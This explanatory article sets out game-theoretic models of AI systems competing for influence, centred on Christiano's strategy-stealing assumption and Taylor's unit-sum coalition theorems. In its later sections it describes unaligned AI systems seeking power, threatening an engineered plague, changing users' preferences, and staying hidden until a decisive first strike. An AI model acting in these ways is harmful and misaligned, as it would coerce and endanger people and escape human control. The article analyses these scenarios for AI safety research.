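# How game theory models AI systems competing for influence

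## What it means for AI systems to compete for influence

Game theory studies situations where the result of one agent's choice depends on what other agents choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* lists chess, elections, wage bargaining and the arms race among its examples. Researchers who think about advanced AI have applied the theory to a possible future in which several AI systems with different goals each control some of the resources that decide what happens. Resources are whatever an agent can spend to gain influence, such as computing power, money, energy or weapons. Influence is the degree to which an agent's goals shape the final outcome. Researchers use these game-theory models to try to work out whether each system would keep about the share of influence it started with, one would take nearly everything, or they would strike a bargain.

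### One ruler or many

Competition for influence contrasts with a world run by one system, for which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. The agency could be an AI or a world government. Under a singleton, there is no contest at the highest level to model, and the future depends on that agency's goals.

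*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, gives a usable definition of the opposite case. The systems have different goals, each holds only part of the power to make decisions and carry them out, and none can destroy or control the others. The situation must also last for a significant time, though not forever. Requiring that no system can destroy another is stricter than most models need, since several of them are used to examine whether one system could gain that ability.

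In a game-theoretic model, copies of one AI system count as a single player if they share a goal and coordinate well, even if there are a thousand of them. Two copies that pursue incompatible goals for different owners count as separate players.

A world with many AI systems could still be bad for people. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a "multipolar" scenario in which many systems of similar ability compete and cooperate with one another while humans lose all say in the result. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no power in the world even though no single human rules it. Most of the models allow humans to be among the players, alone or with AI systems that act for them.

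### Rival systems and rival developers

The phrase "AI race" usually refers to the contest between the companies or states that build AI, rather than between AI systems themselves. The players in that contest are human organisations that want profit, prestige or national power, and one of their main choices is how much time to spend making a system safe before they release it. Carlsmith describes how a developer that would have taken more care if its lead were secure can cut corners to stay ahead, after which its competitors do the same and the pressure on everyone rises. Carlsmith also doubts that this must happen. Drug companies gain from being first to market too, and safety in that industry has not collapsed, possibly because regulation, legal liability and customers maintain it.

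The race between developers affects the contest between systems because it helps determine how many systems there are and what each starts with. But a result about one does not carry over to the other. If two companies agreed to stop racing, the systems they had already deployed could still have incompatible goals.

### A game with two AI systems

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, want the same fixed stock of computing power. Each can either claim it or hold back, and they choose at the same time. If both make the same choice, they split the stock evenly. If only one claims it, that system gets three quarters. In the table, A's share comes first.

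| | B presses | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A presses | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| A holds back | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.50, 0.50 |

A and B are the players. A strategy is a full plan of what a player will do whenever it has to choose, which in this game means one choice. A payoff is a number for how good the result is for a player, and here it is the player's share. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. If both hold back, either could raise its share from 0.50 to 0.75 by pressing, so that is not an equilibrium. If both press, a system that backed down alone would drop to 0.25, so neither has a reason to change. Both pressing is the only equilibrium, and it gives the systems the same even split as both holding back.

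With three or more systems, some could form a coalition, a set of players who choose their actions jointly. Whether a coalition holds together depends partly on whether its members can make binding agreements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes cooperative game theory, which allows binding agreements before play, from non-cooperative game theory, which does not.

The game in the table is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two players' actions swaps their payoffs. It is also a constant-sum game, because the payoffs in every cell add up to the same total, so one system's gain is the other's loss. More specifically, it is a unit-sum game, because the payoffs are non-negative shares that add up to 1. Jessica Taylor defines the general version for *n* players in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. Each player *i* chooses an action *a*ᵢ and receives a share *s*ᵢ(*x*,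 *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), where *x* is an unknown fact about the world. No share is negative, and the *n* shares always sum to 1. A commenter on the post noted that subtracting 1/*n* from every payoff gives a zero-sum game, in which the payoffs add up to 0. The subtraction doesn't change any player's incentives.

Symmetry and constant sum are separate properties, though they often occur together and are easy to confuse. A small change to the example can remove either one while preserving the other.

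The game becomes asymmetric if A owns the data centres and a fifth of the stock moves from B to A in every cell. The payoffs still add up to 1, but A now gets 0.95 when it alone presses, while B gets only 0.55 when it alone does. Pressing is still the better choice for both, so A ends with 0.70 and B with 0.30, and A keeps its full initial advantage.

Suppose instead that a clash destroys four tenths of the stock, so that each system gets 0.30 when both press. The game is still symmetric, but it is no longer constant-sum. It is now a Prisoners' Dilemma, because pressing is still each system's better choice whatever the other does, but when both press, both end up worse off than if both had held back.

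If the clash is more destructive and leaves each side with only 0.10, the game changes again. A system that expects its rival to press now does better to hold back and take 0.25. There are two equilibria in which one system presses and the other holds back, and each system prefers the one in which it presses. Game theorists call this structure Chicken. There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where the players choose at random with set probabilities. Each system presses with probability 5/8 and expects a share of about 0.34, and on average the two destroy nearly a third of what they are competing for.

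Commitment, the ability to bind oneself now to a later action so that others can rely on it, also starts to matter in Chicken. If A could visibly bind itself to pressing, B's best reply would be to hold back. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, thinks such systems might be able to do this, for instance by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. It expects such commitments to make new forms of cooperation possible, but warns that several parties might lock in incompatible demands. In the example, both systems would bind themselves to press before either had seen the other do so, and each would get 0.10.

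Even if the stock of computing power is fixed, the sum of the payoffs may not be, because payoffs measure what the players care about, and two systems may not value computing power in the same way. If A needs half the stock for its goal and has no use for more, then a cell in which A holds three quarters wastes a quarter, which A could give to B without losing anything. A unit-sum model leaves this out because it counts every extra share as worth the same to whichever system gets it. That is a substantial assumption about what the systems want, separate from any assumption about how much computing power exists.

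### Strategy-stealing in board games

One of the main terms in the debate over AI comes from an old argument about symmetric board games such as Hex. In Hex, two players, Red and Blue, take turns placing stones on a rhombus-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Red tries to join one pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain of stones, and Blue tries to join the other pair. A full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one of them, so there are no draws. Since the game is also finite and both players can see the whole board, one of them must have a winning strategy, a plan that wins against any play.

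The mathematician John Nash, who rediscovered Hex at Princeton in 1948, showed that the player who moves first has a winning strategy. *Infinite Hex is a Draw* (Hamkins and Leonessi, 2023) gives a short version of the proof.

1. Suppose that Blue, moving second, has a winning strategy.
2. Red places a stone anywhere and from then on pretends it is not there. Red can now act as the player who moves second.
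3. Red follows Blue's winning strategy, with the colours swapped and the board reflected so that it fits Red's sides.
4. If the strategy ever calls for the cell under the ignored stone, Red already has that cell. Red plays in some other empty cell and ignores the new stone instead.
5. An extra stone of one's own never does any harm in Hex, so Red wins. But by step 1 Blue wins too, which is impossible. Blue therefore has no winning strategy, and Red must have one.

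The plan that Red borrows in this proof turns out not to exist, and the proof doesn't show Red what to play. In *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, Bodwin and Grossman (2019) studied two broad families of games in which such a proof works, one of them modelled on Hex, and showed that finding the good opening move is PSPACE-hard. That means it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for problems like that. Their simplest illustration starts from any two-player game without draws and adds an opening move in which the first player picks which side to play. The first player can win by picking the winning side, but knowing which side that is requires solving the original game.

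The argument depends on several conditions, and a contest between AI systems meets few of them.

- There are two players, and one of them wins. With three players, showing that one cannot force a win says little about which of the others can. Influence also comes in shares, with no single winner.
- The players take turns. The thief gives up a turn, in effect, to get into the other player's seat. AI systems would act at the same time, and go on acting.
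- Both have equal moves with equal results. Modern Go breaks this condition by giving the second player compensation points, and the argument then fails.
- An extra move never hurts. In chess it can, because there are positions in which any move makes things worse. Reversed Hex, in which a player who completes a chain loses, is a cleaner test: Lagarias and Sleator, in *Who Wins Misère Hex?*, proved that the first player can win when the number of cells along a side is even and the second player when it is odd. For an AI system, an early grab for resources might be the thing that unites its rivals.

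In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano uses the name for a different claim, that any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence has an equally effective analogue for a human group of similar size. (An unaligned AI is one that does not pursue what the people it acts for want.) The mathematics behind this claim comes from Taylor's unit-sum games, in which many players all act at once. Unlike the Hex argument, it uses neither a spare move nor a proof by contradiction. Both rely on symmetry, the idea that what works for one side would work equally well for the other. But Red copies a strategy only within a proof, while a human group would have to find the rival's strategy, or one as good, and carry it out.

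### Where the models part

The models of AI competition give different answers mostly because they differ on five questions.

- Can strategies be copied, or do some of them work only for agents with particular goals or particular weaknesses?
- Is the total fixed, or can fighting shrink it and trade enlarge it?
- Do returns rise with size, so that a system with twice the resources of its rival gets more than twice the influence?
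- Can agents commit themselves in ways that others can check and rely on?
- Is power one quantity, as the formal measures of it imply, or do money, weapons and the ability to persuade people buy different things?

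## The view that influence stays in proportion to starting resources

Suppose that unaligned AI systems control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Christiano's 2019 essay on strategy-stealing gives a reason to think humans would still have about 99% of the influence in the end. The humans can act as 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI systems. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI systems do, there are 100 equal contestants, and by symmetry each can expect a hundredth of the total influence.

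The argument responds to a worry about compounding, which the blog post *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* explains with hedge funds. If two funds start with equal amounts and one doubles its money every year while the other triples its own, the slower fund holds less than 2% of their combined money after ten years. A small mistake could compound in the same way, so a fund with $1 million that accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor might lose far more than a tenth of its position. But the large fund can split its remaining $900,000 into nine funds of $100,000, each investing as the competitor does. All ten funds then have the same expected return, so the original owner keeps 90%. Splitting the fund only makes the comparison exact. If $900,000 allows better investments than $100,000 does, the owner can keep the fund whole and make those instead.

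This view can hold even if people are less capable than AI systems. In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith separates the labour that gets something done from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a security guard supplies the values, and the guard supplies the labour. Carlsmith expects human labour to become hopelessly uncompetitive once AI is advanced enough, but human values could still compete if equally capable AI systems worked for them. Carlsmith imagines a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser, a standard example of an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The utilitarian does whatever the maximiser does, whether fighting or trading, until the end, when the utilitarian turns its resources into happiness and the maximiser turns its resources into paperclips.

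### Why a majority might be able to copy

Christiano starts from the claim that the long-run outcome depends on which outcomes are possible and how much weight each set of preferences gets. He thinks present decisions hardly affect the range of possible outcomes, because that range depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can reach yet. Settling space sooner would bring in only slightly more resources, because human decisions shift the date by decades, while the stars change over many millions of years. So apart from causing extinction, the main thing anyone can do today is change the weights. Weights are relative, so competition over them is roughly constant-sum.

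That step also depends on the parties wasting little of what they are dividing. Christiano expects groups with different preferences to approach efficient outcomes over time, because any inefficient outcome could be changed in a way that all of them would prefer. He acknowledges that this is not obvious, because bargaining can fail.

Preferences have weight today largely because the people who hold them control money and other resources. Copying an unaligned AI's strategy looks easiest when the aim is to gain these resources. An aligned AI can run the same business or make the same investments, with the profits going into a different bank account.

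Some strategies work by helping others. For example, an agent might prefer to deal with those who share its values, so that their influence grows along with its own. Another group can copy this strategy if it has enough like-minded partners, meaning that its values are at least as common as those of the group it copies. A minority may therefore be unable to copy a majority. Copying thus favours whoever starts with more, and it protects humans only as long as they and the AI systems that serve them are the larger side.

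Christiano's example of a strategy that is hard to copy is a clever maneuver in a parliament with obscure rules, where the maneuver advances one set of values and has no equivalent for any other. The most a disadvantaged group could do is keep open the option of setting up a different parliament that doesn't favor particular values. Christiano is unsure whether even that would be enough.

The strategy that humans copy must also be useful to them. A paperclip maximiser can pursue its goal directly, but humans do not yet know what they want in the long run, so they need flexible influence that they can direct later. Christiano expects that a good plan for a particular long-term goal can usually be turned into a good plan for acquiring flexible influence. In reply to a reader, Christiano wrote that even an aligned AI that understood nothing about its user should do no worse than finding a strategy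 that would help with many different long-term goals.

Christiano uses "stealing" to mean that the aligned AI would run whatever procedure its rival used to find its strategy. If that procedure turns up useful facts about how to gain influence, both sides learn them. The aligned AI does not have to watch its rival and imitate its moves, so the rival could not protect itself by keeping them secret. A commenter objected that the two cannot run literally the same search, because the rival's procedure starts from a fixed long-term goal, which the aligned AI lacks. Christiano agreed that the aligned AI would be looking for flexible influence instead, and said that the assumption concerns whether this works as well.

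The assumption depends on solving the alignment problem. If people could build smart AI systems but could not choose their goals, "build a very smart AI" would be a good strategy only for someone who already wanted what such systems want. Christiano considers this the most important way the assumption could fail. Part of the assumption's appeal is that it also gives alignment research a more modest target. An aligned AI would not need to know what a good future looks like, as long as it kept its users competitive while they worked that out.

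Christiano says there is no clean argument for strategy-stealing and lists eleven ways it could fail, most of them based on real differences between humans and AI systems. He concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, and that its failures can then be studied one at a time. Some readers took the list as proof that the assumption is mostly false. Christiano adds that a large majority need not rely on copying a minority's strategy, since it could stop the minority from doing something harmful. On this view, the majority can get at least a proportional share of influence and may well get more.

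### Copying without knowing the facts

Taylor came to unit-sum games, which supply the mathematics for this view, from a puzzle about beliefs. In an earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user’s behalf doesn’t always require good priors*, Taylor imagines that in ten years the sun will turn either green or blue. Nobody knows which, and people disagree in ways that no evidence will settle. Some solar panels absorb green light and others blue. The puzzle is which panels an AI system should buy for a user who has no settled view about the sun.

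Taylor proposes that the AI match the market. If 60% of the panels that everyone buys are green-absorbing, the AI spends 60% of the user's budget on those and 40% on blue-absorbing ones. Suppose there are 100 panels in all and the user can afford 10. The user buys 6 of the 60 green-absorbing panels and 4 of the 40 blue-absorbing ones, and so gets a tenth of the world's solar energy whichever colour the sun turns. If the AI had spent the whole budget on green-absorbing panels while everyone else kept to the 60:40 mix, the user would get about 16% of the energy under a green sun and none under a blue one.

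A user with well-founded beliefs about the sun could do better by betting on them than by copying others. But a user who copies loses no relative influence in either case, and the AI only needs to know what the others are buying. Taylor extends the idea to other ways agents might differ, such as how much they care about the distant future or which parts of the universe they would prefer to settle. An aligned AI could estimate which kinds of power an unaligned AI would seek and acquire the same kinds for its user.

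### The theorem for majorities

*Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* turns this into a theorem. The colour of the sun is an example of *x*, the unknown fact that helps to determine each player's share *s*ᵢ(*x*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ). With *n* players, the game is symmetric if, whenever the players trade actions among themselves, the shares move with the actions. In symbols, for every permutation *p* of the players,

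*s*ᵢ(*x*, *a*ₚ₍₁₎, …, *a*ₚ₍ₙ₎) = *s*ₚ₍ᵢ₎(*x*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ).

On the left, player *i* takes the action that belonged to player *p*(*i*), and so gets what player *p*(*i*) used to get. (Taylor's post applies the permutation to the player and to the actions on the same side of the equation. With three or more players, that version would force everyone's share to be equal whatever they did, so the proofs need the version given here.)

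A coalition's policy is a probability distribution over its members' joint actions. So the members can randomise and coordinate their random choices, for instance by all basing their actions on the same coin toss.

Suppose a majority coalition faces a minority made up of the other *m* players, and *q* is the number of whole groups of *m* players that fit into the majority. Taylor's Theorem 2 shows that if the majority knows the minority's policy, it can choose a policy that gives it an expected share of at least *q*/(*q* + 1), whatever *x* is.

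1. Treat everyone outside the majority as one coalition, and call its policy π. If the outsiders really form several coalitions that act separately, their policies taken together still make up one distribution over joint actions, so nothing is lost.
2. Pick out *q* groups of *m* players from the majority. A few players may be left over. They can take any fixed action.
3. Each of the *q* groups draws its members' actions from π, independently of the other groups and of the minority.
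4. There are now *q* + 1 groups of the same size, the minority among them, and all of them choose in the same way. Exchanging any two of these groups changes none of the probabilities. Because the game is symmetric, all *q* + 1 groups therefore have the same expected share, and this holds for every value of *x*.
5. These *q* + 1 equal amounts cannot add up to more than 1, so the minority expects at most 1/(*q* + 1). The majority, including any leftover players, gets everything else, which is at least *q*/(*q* + 1).

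This generalises the argument about 99 groups. Even a large, divided majority could carry out the strategy, because its groups act independently. Each group only has to be as well coordinated internally as the minority is.

The guarantee is about expected shares, however, and Christiano also states the conclusion in terms of expectation. An expected share of 99% is compatible with a contest in which one of the 100 groups ends up with everything and the AI has a 1% chance of being that group. The theorem puts no limit on how widely the results are spread, which matters to anyone who cares mainly about avoiding the worst outcome.

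### How large the majority has to be

Since *q* counts whole groups, the guarantee rises in steps.

| Majority's share of the players | Minority-sized groups that fit (*q*) | Guaranteed expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 99% |
| 90% | 9 | 90% |
| 75% | 3 | 75% |
| 74% | 2 | 66.7% |
| 67% | 2 | 66.7% |
| 60% | 1 | 50% |
| 51% | 1 | 50% |

A majority of 99% or 75% divides evenly into groups the size of the minority and secures influence in full proportion to its size. A majority of 60% can form only one group the size of the 40% minority. The remaining 20% are too few to form a second group, and in the worst case they contribute nothing, so the majority secures only 50% of the influence.

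With *r* players left over, the guarantee falls short of the majority's proportion by *r*/(*n*(*q* + 1)). The gap is widest for a majority of just under two thirds, which can fall almost 17 percentage points short. For any majority above 90%, the gap is less than one point. The steps therefore make no practical difference in the situation Christiano describes, but they would if humans and unaligned AI systems were more evenly matched.

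### Two players who beat three

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong showed that a majority is bound to lose in a certain symmetric game. No policy can therefore always get the majority its full proportion, so a better proof could not eliminate the gap.

Five players each choose red or blue. Those who chose the less popular colour win, and each of the others pays 1, which the winners split equally. If everyone chooses the same colour, no money changes hands. Two players form a coalition, and one chooses red while the other chooses blue. The remaining three act together and may see the coalition's choices before they decide. They can either all choose the same colour or split two to one.

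If all three choose the same colour, say blue, there are four blues and one red. The red player gains 4 and each blue player loses 1. The coalition of two therefore gets 4 − 1 = +3, and the coalition of three gets −3.

If the three split, say with two on blue and one on red, there are three blue players and two red players in all. Each red player gains 3/2 and each blue player loses 1. The two have one player on each color, so their total is 3/2 − 1 = +1/2. The three have a total of 3/2 − 2 = −1/2.

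Choosing red instead of blue only swaps the names of the colours, so the three always lose, and −1/2 is the best they can do. To make the game unit-sum, add 1 to each player's payoff and divide by 5. The three then get (3 − 1/2)/5 = 1/2 if they split and nothing if they all choose the same colour. They are 60% of the players and can get 50% of the total payoff, which is exactly what Theorem 2 guarantees, so no better general guarantee is possible for a majority of that size.

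The theorem treats a coalition as a single agent and does not establish whether its members have any reason to stay. When the three split, two of them match the opposing pair and the third joins whichever colour then becomes the more popular. Armstrong points out that those two could do better by abandoning the third. Each pair would then come out 1/2 ahead, and the fifth player would lose what they gained. In unit-sum terms, the two deserters would split half of the total between themselves instead of sharing that half with the third member.

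This game puts a majority at a disadvantage when it has an odd number of members. With seven players and the same rules, a majority of four can put two members on each colour, beat the other three and get two thirds of the total. To hold those four to the guaranteed half, the game needs three colours. Armstrong's general version has as many colours as the minority has members, and each minority member picks a different one. A majority with *r* players left over then loses at least *r*/(*q* + 1) in money, which again gives it a share of *q*/(*q* + 1). So for every size of minority there is a game in which the guarantee is exact, but someone has to design the rules for that size. The result shows that symmetry alone cannot rule out such outcomes, but it gives no reason to think that a contest over computing power or money would look like this.

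### Majorities that take nearly everything

Theorem 2 gives a lower bound on the majority's share, and Theorem 1 shows that this share can be arbitrarily close to 1. For any number of players and any ε > 0, Taylor constructs a symmetric unit-sum game in which every coalition with more than half of the players can get an expected share of at least 1 − ε.

Each player picks one of *k* actions, where *k* is at least 1/ε, and the players who picked the most popular action split everything equally. Ties go to the lower-numbered action. If a majority coalition picks an action at random and all its members take it, that action is the most popular whatever anyone else does. An outsider has a 1/*k* chance of picking the same action. One who does shares with more than half of the *n* players and so receives less than 2/*n* of the total. There are fewer than *n*/2 outsiders, so their combined expected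 share is below 1/*k*, which is at most ε.

In a game with 100 players and 100 actions, for instance, a coalition of 51 can expect more than 99% of the total, even though the rules treat all the players alike.

Together the theorems undercut the idea that symmetry alone keeps influence in proportion to resources. Symmetry protects a large majority from falling much below its proportion, but it guarantees a minority almost nothing. If humans held 99% of the world's resources, that protection would be reassuring, and Taylor calls Theorem 2 good news for anyone who expects most powerful AI systems to be aligned. If humans held 40%, they would have no such guarantee, even if they could copy everything the AI systems did. In the game above, the 49 outsiders can coordinate on a random action just as the 51 do, but this doesn't help them because the larger group decides which action counts.

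The construction may be hard to reproduce in practice because the majority has to keep its random choice secret until everyone has acted. An outsider who learned of it could pick the same action. Taylor thinks a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, which makes it implausible that a large group could keep such a secret. Theorem 2 is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't require any group larger than the minority to share a secret.

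### What the theorem takes for granted

To copy the minority's policy, the majority has to know it. How much this matters depends on *x*. If the majority knew *x*, it would not need to know the minority's policy. The two coalitions would be playing an ordinary constant-sum game, and if each had finitely many actions, John von Neumann's minimax theorem would apply. The theorem implies that if a side can secure a certain amount whenever it knows the other side's policy, it also has a single policy that secures the same amount without that knowledge. The majority would still have to find this policy, which could mean solving the whole game.

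When *x* is unknown, there may be no such policy. A buyer of solar panels who knows neither the future colour of the sun nor what the others are buying cannot be sure that any mix will preserve its share. If it buys some of each kind while the others all buy green-absorbing panels, its share shrinks if the sun turns green. If it buys only green-absorbing panels, it could be left with nothing if the sun turns blue. So the majority can rely on the theorem without understanding the world only if it knows what its rivals are doing, and a rival that wanted to stay ahead would have good reason to hide that.

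Taylor regards a different gap as the major problem. In the theorem, any player can take the same action with the same effect, but in reality, what an agent should do to gain resources depends on where it is and what it already has. Suppose an AI system's servers stand next to a hydroelectric dam and it buys the dam's spare electricity. A human group on another continent can't copy that purchase, but it could perhaps copy the rule behind it, "buy the cheapest power within reach". Taylor suggests that actions in the model should stand for such rules, which turn an agent's circumstances into a plan. But many different rules would have led to the same purchase. To copy the right one, the human group would have to infer from the AI's behaviour what the AI would have done in the group's position. Taylor leaves open how anyone could do that. Christiano's version avoids the inference by having the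 aligned AI run the same kind of search from its own position, but it assumes that the aligned AI can search equally well.

Finally, the theorem is about players, whereas Christiano's argument is about resources. Applying the theorem to his argument requires dividing the world's resources into units of equal price and treating each unit as a player. If humans hold 99% of resources, they then hold 99 of 100 units, any of which could do what the AI's unit does. But if the AI's 1% consists of data centres and much of the human 99% consists of farmland and houses, the units do not allow the same actions, and the game is no longer symmetric.

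Even when units are equal, influence need not rise in proportion to resources. Forty units under one command may achieve far more than forty separate ones, and the theorem still holds as long as any other forty could do the same. Taylor's results are therefore compatible with increasing returns to size, which endanger the minority.

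## The view that the contest is not symmetric

Most of the eleven failures on Christiano's list have something in common. Gaining influence is easier for agents with some goals than for agents with others, so a human group that copied an unaligned AI's strategy would get less out of it. (One item doesn't fit. It concerns civilisations that exist only inside simulations, where Christiano sees no obvious reason for copying to fail.)

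Some of these objections are to a premise of Taylor's Theorem 2, such as the premise that any player can take the same action with the same effect, or that the shares always add up to 1. If such a premise is false, humans could copy faithfully and still lose ground. Other objections are to the theorem's application. On this view, people won't use the theorem's strategy, perhaps because they spend their resources on other things or because the AI systems they rely on work for somebody else.

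### Goals that are easier to build in

Christiano worries most that people may learn to build smart AI systems without learning to choose their goals. The contest would then be asymmetric, because some goals are easier than others to give to a machine. Developers can check whether a system has made more paperclips, but they can't easily check whether it has done what people would want after long reflection. Even a partial solution might leave the human side with an "alignment tax", the extra resources or lost performance involved in making a system aligned.

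Institutions have a similar problem. If large groups of people work much better when they pursue something like a short-term metric, society may end up serving such metrics even if its members want something else. Christiano expects crude short-term thinking to correct itself eventually, and worries more about subtler versions. He is less concerned about institutions than about AI, because he thinks institutions are currently much weaker than individual humans in the sense that matters here.

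Copying has already failed in this way once, between generations. A 16th-century noble with very specific wishes for the distant future had no good way to act on them, because later generations would form their own values. He could therefore have had much less influence than an equally wealthy noble who trusted later generations to choose well and only had to wait. Christiano calls this the most important historical failure of strategy-stealing, but it doesn't trouble him much. He is inclined to let later generations decide, as earlier ones did for his own, and he thinks there is a good chance that machines will make most decisions within 60 years, after which handing over to the next generation would be optional.

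### Dependence on living, persuadable people

An aligned AI would probably want to keep humans alive, both because they want to live and because they need time to work out what else they want. An AI that cares only about paperclips could exploit this by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. Humans and their aligned AI can't make the same threat in return, but they might be able to threaten the complex infrastructure that a machine-only value system depends on, which could turn out to be more fragile than people.

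Christiano traces the problem to the way an aligned AI's goal is specified. "Do what this person wants" is a simple instruction only while the person is available to consult. He thinks putting people into storage and reviving them later would be workable, though most would hate a world that required it, and he expects it won't be necessary.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* suggests that if an AI has a plan to kill all humans, people could copy the thinking behind it, since they have no use for the plan itself. Copying the thinking helps if people are losing because they are bad at finding plans. It does not help if the AI's best available plan is better than any available to people, since the results would then be unequal even if both sides searched equally well.

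If the aligned AI serves "whatever Paul wants", an attacker can also succeed by changing what Paul wants, without killing anyone. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but Christiano expects this to be a much greater sacrifice than physically isolating themselves from danger.

A related asymmetry would exist even if only humans were competing. It may be easier to convert people to a simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, than to a subtle one. People with easily spread values can then use persuasion as a strategy that others cannot copy. Christiano ranks this above the problem of fragility because it matters even before powerful AI exists. He endorses some changes of mind, which complicates the matter, but he would not accept a result reached by searching through every possible argument until one worked.

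### Easier agreement around simple goals

Two AI systems whose goals can be written down exactly could agree on an explicit compromise and pursue it together. People who want flexible influence cannot do this, because they don't yet know what they would be trading. They need some way of governing whatever they produce jointly, which leads to disputes. Unaligned AI systems with 1% of the world's resources might therefore form one very efficient coalition, while humans with the other 99% fail to form 99 coalitions that work as well.

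This is an objection to Theorem 2's premise that each of those groups coordinates as well internally as the minority does. But the damage can be no larger than the efficiency that a tightly unified coalition gains, and it shrinks as human governance improves. Christiano thinks people who want flexible influence already have acceptable ways to coordinate. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and AI safety writer who first stressed this failure, is less confident that coordination will become easy, even in the long run.

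### Threats that a majority cannot copy

In Christiano's example of a destructive threat, 99% of agents hold one set of values, X, and 1% hold another, Y. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless everything is split evenly. The table shows how the resulting percentages, with X's first, depend on what Y would do if X refused.

| | Y would carry out the threat | Y would back down |
|---|---|---|
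| X gives in | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| X refuses | 0, 0 | 99, 1 |

X must choose between a certain 50% and a gamble on 99%. If it cares only about its expected share, it should give in whenever it thinks there is more than a 49.5% chance that Y will carry out its threat. Y risks only its 1% by binding itself to the threat and gets 50% if X yields, so doing this is worthwhile if there is more than a 2% chance that X will yield.

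X could likewise threaten to destroy everything unless Y gave up half of its holding. But X would be risking its 99% to gain half a percentage point, so it would need to be about 99.5% sure that Y would yield. Both sides can make this threat, but it is a good strategy only for the side with little to lose.

Dividing the majority into 99 groups makes matters worse. If each of them copied Y and demanded half the world, the 100 demands would add up to fifty times what exists, and any group that carried out its threat would leave everyone with nothing. By Theorem 2's symmetry argument, all 100 groups still expect equal shares, and the minority still gets no more than a hundredth of the total. But the proof then assigns the rest to the majority by assuming a constant sum, and that assumption fails because a catastrophe would leave nothing to assign.

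Christiano has no firm view on how serious this is, though he "could imagine it being a big deal". He is less worried about recklessness, where agents who don't mind risking the world can use productive but dangerous technologies that cautious agents avoid. His reason is that extinction seems much easier to cause on purpose than by accident. Fewer people are trying to cause it, but he doesn't think they are few enough to make accidents the larger risk.

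A commenter on the essay pointed out a less overt version of the same problem. Everyone benefits when the world avoids a catastrophe, but a group with 1% of the resources has only 1% of the total at stake. It can leave precautions to the larger groups and use the resources it saves to grow. Some agents may also want others to have less, and they would gain by destroying others' resources even if they captured none.

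Christiano's alternative to copying is for the majority to stop the minority. The X-agents could inspect the Y-agents' laboratories and take away any weapon before it was finished. This uses the majority's size directly, whereas copying only matches the minority group by group. It is also harder, because the majority has to act together and notice the danger in time. The strategy would fail against a small group that stayed hidden until it could make a decisive first strike. If the X-agents discover the weapon only when they receive the threat, they face the same game as in the table above.

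### Spending and saving

People want many things besides influence over the distant future. Suppose unaligned AI systems invest all of their 1% in gaining such influence, while humans invest a tenth of their 99% and spend the rest on living well. The amounts invested are then 1 and 9.9, so the AI systems' share of influence is 1/10.9, or about 9%. Their influence has grown about ninefold through a strategy that humans could have copied.

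The theorem still applies to the resources that humans commit, which keep their share from then on, but not to those they leave uncommitted. Christiano therefore describes the AI systems' gain as a one-time advantage, and adds that a majority might win some of it back by taxing savers.

Whether the loss happens only once depends on what "a tenth" means. In the calculation above, humans set aside a tenth of their wealth and never draw on it. If they instead keep all their wealth invested but consume nine tenths of the returns every year, their share of the total keeps shrinking. With a return of 10% a year, the AI systems' holdings grow by 10% and the humans' by 1%. If the AI systems start with 1% of the wealth and humans with 99%, their holdings are equal after about 54 years, and the AI systems eventually own nearly everything.

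Christiano acknowledges that differences in spending are only part of the problem, because an agent that cares only about the future might also expand more ruthlessly, or accept hardships in its own defence that people would refuse. Carlsmith takes this further in the 2025 talk, worrying that "locust-like" values, which favour growth and power for their own sake, might outcompete a concern for beauty or for preventing suffering even if people had solved the technical problem of alignment. Christiano expects most human preferences to be compatible with defence and gathering resources, though he isn't confident.

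Dai thought that calling the advantage one-time was "too glib", because if people would conclude on reflection that they should have cared far more about the long term, a single loss could still destroy much of the future's potential value. Christiano replied that he shared part of this concern. He particularly worried that people would hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and he thought this probably belonged on his list too.

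### AI systems that defer to their users

To make AI systems safe, Christiano wants them to be corrigible, meaning roughly that they accept correction and leave their users in control. Dai's main objection was that a system that respects its users' short-term wishes will also defer to their mistakes, while its rival plans for the long term with superhuman skill. If the users have to decide which resources are worth having, they may overlook some that matter, such as a strategic location or a technology that takes decades to develop.

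Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. The player can see that the program is getting the better positions, but knowing that doesn't help. The only remedy is to hand every move to another program that plays directly to win, ignoring the player's own ideas about how to do so. Once people have handed over every decision, it is hard to see in what sense their AI still defers to them.

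Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant a wish such as "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control of the company", rather than something like "start a car company, I hear those are profitable". If the user expects other agents' resources to prove more useful, an AI that cares what the user wants will go after those resources too. He also meant preferences on reflection, which the user might endorse only after careful thought. The deployed system would also learn from an even smarter AI, whose valuations of resources would reflect all the information the unaligned systems had.

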